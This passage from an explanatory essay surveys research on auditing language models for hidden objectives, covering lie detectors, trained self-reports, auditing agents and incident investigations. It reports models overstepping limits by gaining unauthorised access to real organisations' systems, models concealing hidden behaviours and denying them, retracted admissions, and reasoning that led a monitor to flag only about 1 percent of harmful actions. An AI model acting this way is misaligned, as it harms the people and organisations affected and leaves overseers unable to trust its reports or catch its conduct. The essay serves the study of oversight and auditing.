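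The rate of true confessions is harder to estimate, because it depends on how a model acquired its objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a particular country. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. Many confessed readily, so the researchers trained them not to, using edited transcripts of their confessions. This made confessions much rarer, but the models trained on documents still confessed more often than those trained on conversations. Nobody knows which group a model with an accidental hidden objective would resemble.

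### When a false denial is not a lie

A lie detector could make denials more informative by separating sincere denials from lies. But a model that denies having a hidden objective is lying only if it believes it has one, and the Llama organism may not have known about its objective. If it didn't, researchers who label its denials as lies will train a detector on wrong labels, or will fault a good detector for missing lies that never occurred. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs their supposed lies contradicted.

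They therefore trained 13 organisms whose written reasoning stated the relevant belief. One assumed its user was a woman. When it translated the user's words into French, it reasoned that it should use feminine forms and did so, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

Cooney and colleagues scored four lie detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt had told models to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained organisms. The fourth detector, a language model that read the organisms' reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the belief.

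The best of the three is a probe that reads a model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" It still scored 0.85 when a model was given the same secret about the user's gender by a prompt rather than by training. The probe's decline therefore seems to come from the training, and an auditor cannot assume that error rates measured on prompted lies apply to lies a model was trained to tell.

Cooney and colleagues also point out that testing lie detectors is circular. Researchers must already know what a model believes to collect examples of its lies, so they can test a detector only on lies that some other method can expose. They think lie detectors may still be useful alongside other tools. But current detectors can't show with at least 95 percent probability that a model doesn't believe it has a given goal.

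### Reports that researchers train

Self-reports look better when researchers train a model to give them. The method in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* starts from a model that may have picked up a hidden behaviour in fine-tuning, together with the fine-tuning data. It compares the model's activations on that data with its activations on ordinary prompts:

behaviour direction = average over fine-tuning prompts − average over ordinary prompts

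The researchers then train an adapter that keeps the model's activations partly aligned with this direction while the model answers general questions about itself. A model that had learned to switch into French might answer in French instead of saying that it switches languages, so they add a penalty that keeps it describing the behaviour in English.

They compared this with an existing method, introspection adapters, in which a single adapter is trained on many model organisms and then used on new models. The test used eight versions of Qwen3 14B, seven of them with a hidden behaviour. They asked each version 100 questions, sampled five answers to each, and counted a question as a success if any answer named the target behaviour. The task-specific adapters succeeded on 66 percent of questions on average and the introspection adapter on 39 percent. The introspection adapter's results also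 varied widely between models. It succeeded on every question for a model that inserted French phrases into its answers and on none for a model that replied entirely in French, where nearly all its answers confidently described some other behaviour. Across all eight models, 59 percent of the introspection adapter's answers named a false behaviour, compared with 29 percent for the task-specific adapters.

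Some evidence suggests that the trained reports depend on what the model has learned. The researchers trained a new adapter at each of five points while one model was learning to switch into French. The adapters' success rate was at most 8 percent when the model had learned little of the behaviour, and above 50 percent once the model had learned most of it. The fine-tuning data were the same throughout, so an adapter that only described the data should have done equally well at every point.

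These reports are better suited to finding out what a model learned than whether it is hiding anything. The adapter was trained on answers that begin by confirming that something about the model is unusual, so it has learned to name something unusual. It often invents the condition that triggers a behaviour even when it describes the behaviour correctly. It also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, and the researchers tested it only on behaviours that models had learned by imitating examples. Human raters agreed with only about 30 percent of a grading program's judgments that a report described a broad tendency beyond the training examples.

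### What auditing agents find

Audits can also go beyond direct questions. In AuditBench, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, a guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The models rarely confessed, but the agent could see behaviours like flattery in their normal replies. The most effective tool, which had a second model write many varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58 percent.

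Tools that read or changed activations helped less. Among models trained on documents and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference with models trained on conversations. Steering models towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes ignored or misread informative results from a tool.

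Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so its success rates measure only how often auditors find a behaviour that is there. A likelihood ratio also needs the rate at which they wrongly flag benign models, which has to be measured on benign models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included some in a test of Anthropic's own audit process. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the three models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage, and an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still have cleared both of these a quarter of the time.

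Activation verbalisers have had some success with a model that did conceal its objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that was trained on invented research describing 52 biases of reward models, and then learned to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. To succeed, an agent had to show that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it added chocolate to recipes. The Decoder reported that, without access to the training data, agents with a verbaliser succeeded in 12 percent of runs and agents with other tools almost never did.

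A method that misses the objective in 88 percent of runs can't provide much reassurance when it finds nothing. The result also depended on which layer the verbaliser read. One trained on a later layer often named particular biases but never connected them with reward models. Agents that could search just the text containing the invented research did well without a verbaliser.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider whether an auditor could just ask a model if it suspects it is being tested. They prefer a verbaliser for two reasons. When asked, the model can reread the whole conversation and reach a conclusion it had not reached before, and it may also answer dishonestly. A verbaliser receives only one activation, so they speculate that it has less room to make new inferences.

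### Whether the models acted for the reasons they gave

After several real incidents in 2026, investigators had to decide why the models involved had acted as they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they often wrote in their reasoning.

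Anthropic withdrew this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, and added a fourth incident. It wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's statements alone to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated while it took harmful actions on the real internet. When the investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1 percent of its steps. This is good evidence that the context biased how the model interpreted its situation, but it doesn't show that the model secretly knew its surroundings were real.

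The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. At later points almost none did, although there was more evidence by then that the environment was real. Describing the answer as a private note that operators would not read raised the rate of acknowledgement from 13 to 27 percent. An auditor who asked only once could have concluded either that the model recognized the possible real effects or that it did not.

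When the model admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56 percent of the time. Anthropic infers that at least one of the two answers was not an honest report. But a challenge might lead a model to sincerely revise its estimate, and Martorell and Bianchi found that asking about a state can change it.

Editing the transcript and rerunning the model gave better evidence about its reasons. If Mythos 5 acted because it believed its surroundings were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it hold back. When such evidence was added at one decision point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead in about 45 percent of runs, the same as before. It reliably abandoned its original route only when a line in the transcript stated outright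 that the system was real. Its stated belief that its surroundings were simulated therefore explains its conduct poorly.

The model may have adopted the simulation as a working assumption, which Friedman and Duede would call acceptance rather than belief. Its own earlier steps may also have made it more likely to continue. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to access made it stop in 90 percent of runs when given immediately before its next step, but in only 40 percent when it took three steps in between.

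The same method gave more support to Claude Opus 4.7's account of itself. The model recognised that its target was a real company but usually said that it had authorisation, because it took the company to be part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model acted against it (69 percent of runs before and 67 percent after). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. So the model's actions depended on signs that it lacked permission, as its stated reason implied. But it had barely examined that reason. It raised the question of permission in only 1.5 percent of reruns, and when investigators asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

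Internal evidence added less. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 steps, and in 44 of those steps a verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. Some descriptions of its answers to the investigators referred to building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that the model was writing such a justification, so the descriptions may have reflected the text rather than a hidden motive. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive on their own. It attributes the model's conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no sign that the model had a goal beyond the assigned task or was explicitly aware that its reasoning was misleading.

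The Mythos 5 case also shows how a self-report can make an audit worse. A monitoring program that read the model's reasoning along with its actions flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat them as having no real consequences. When the investigators removed the reasoning, the program flagged about half of them.

### What further checks add

The table compares a self-report alone with one that an auditor also checks against behaviour or internal states.

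| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report alone | A lead to investigate, and a change in probability if the auditor knows the error rates for similar models | That the model has no hidden objective, or that the stated reason produced the action |
| With behavioural checks | Whether the action changes when the stated reason no longer applies, and whether the report fits conduct in the cases tested | How the model would act in untested situations, or which of several internal processes produced the same conduct |
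| With internal checks | Whether the model carries information that the report leaves out and, if researchers intervene, whether that information affects the action | That a state is a belief or an intention without interpreting behaviour, or that an objective is absent because a tool did not find it |

A self-report alone is even weaker evidence of a model's general tendencies, since Blandfort and Pawar found that models understate their harmful behaviour. For a particular action, the most direct check is usually to change the circumstances the model cites and see whether the action changes, which requires no access to activations. Internal checks matter most when the model may have recognised the behavioural test. They can also help assess the report itself, since high attribution similarity between the report and the choice would be some reason to think they share a source. An auditor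 needs further support for a verbaliser's description, such as the independent test that Šekrst and Geld require, before using it to overrule the model's report.

An auditor with more internal access still needs to know how a method performs on the case at hand. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors for four language models and varied how many layers the detectors could read. Most of the benefit came from the first layer they added. Reading more layers did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the detectors' training data.

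Combining weak pieces of evidence helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. In the illustration at the start, the probability of a hidden objective was 4.6 percent after the model's denial. Suppose a behavioural audit then finds nothing. Assume that such audits miss 42 percent of models with hidden objectives, as the best AuditBench tool did, and clear 95 percent of models without them. If the audit's errors were independent of the self-report's, the probability would fall to 2.1 percent. But a model that conceals its objective well enough to make its denial uninformative is also more likely to pass the behavioural audit, so the actual probability would be higher.
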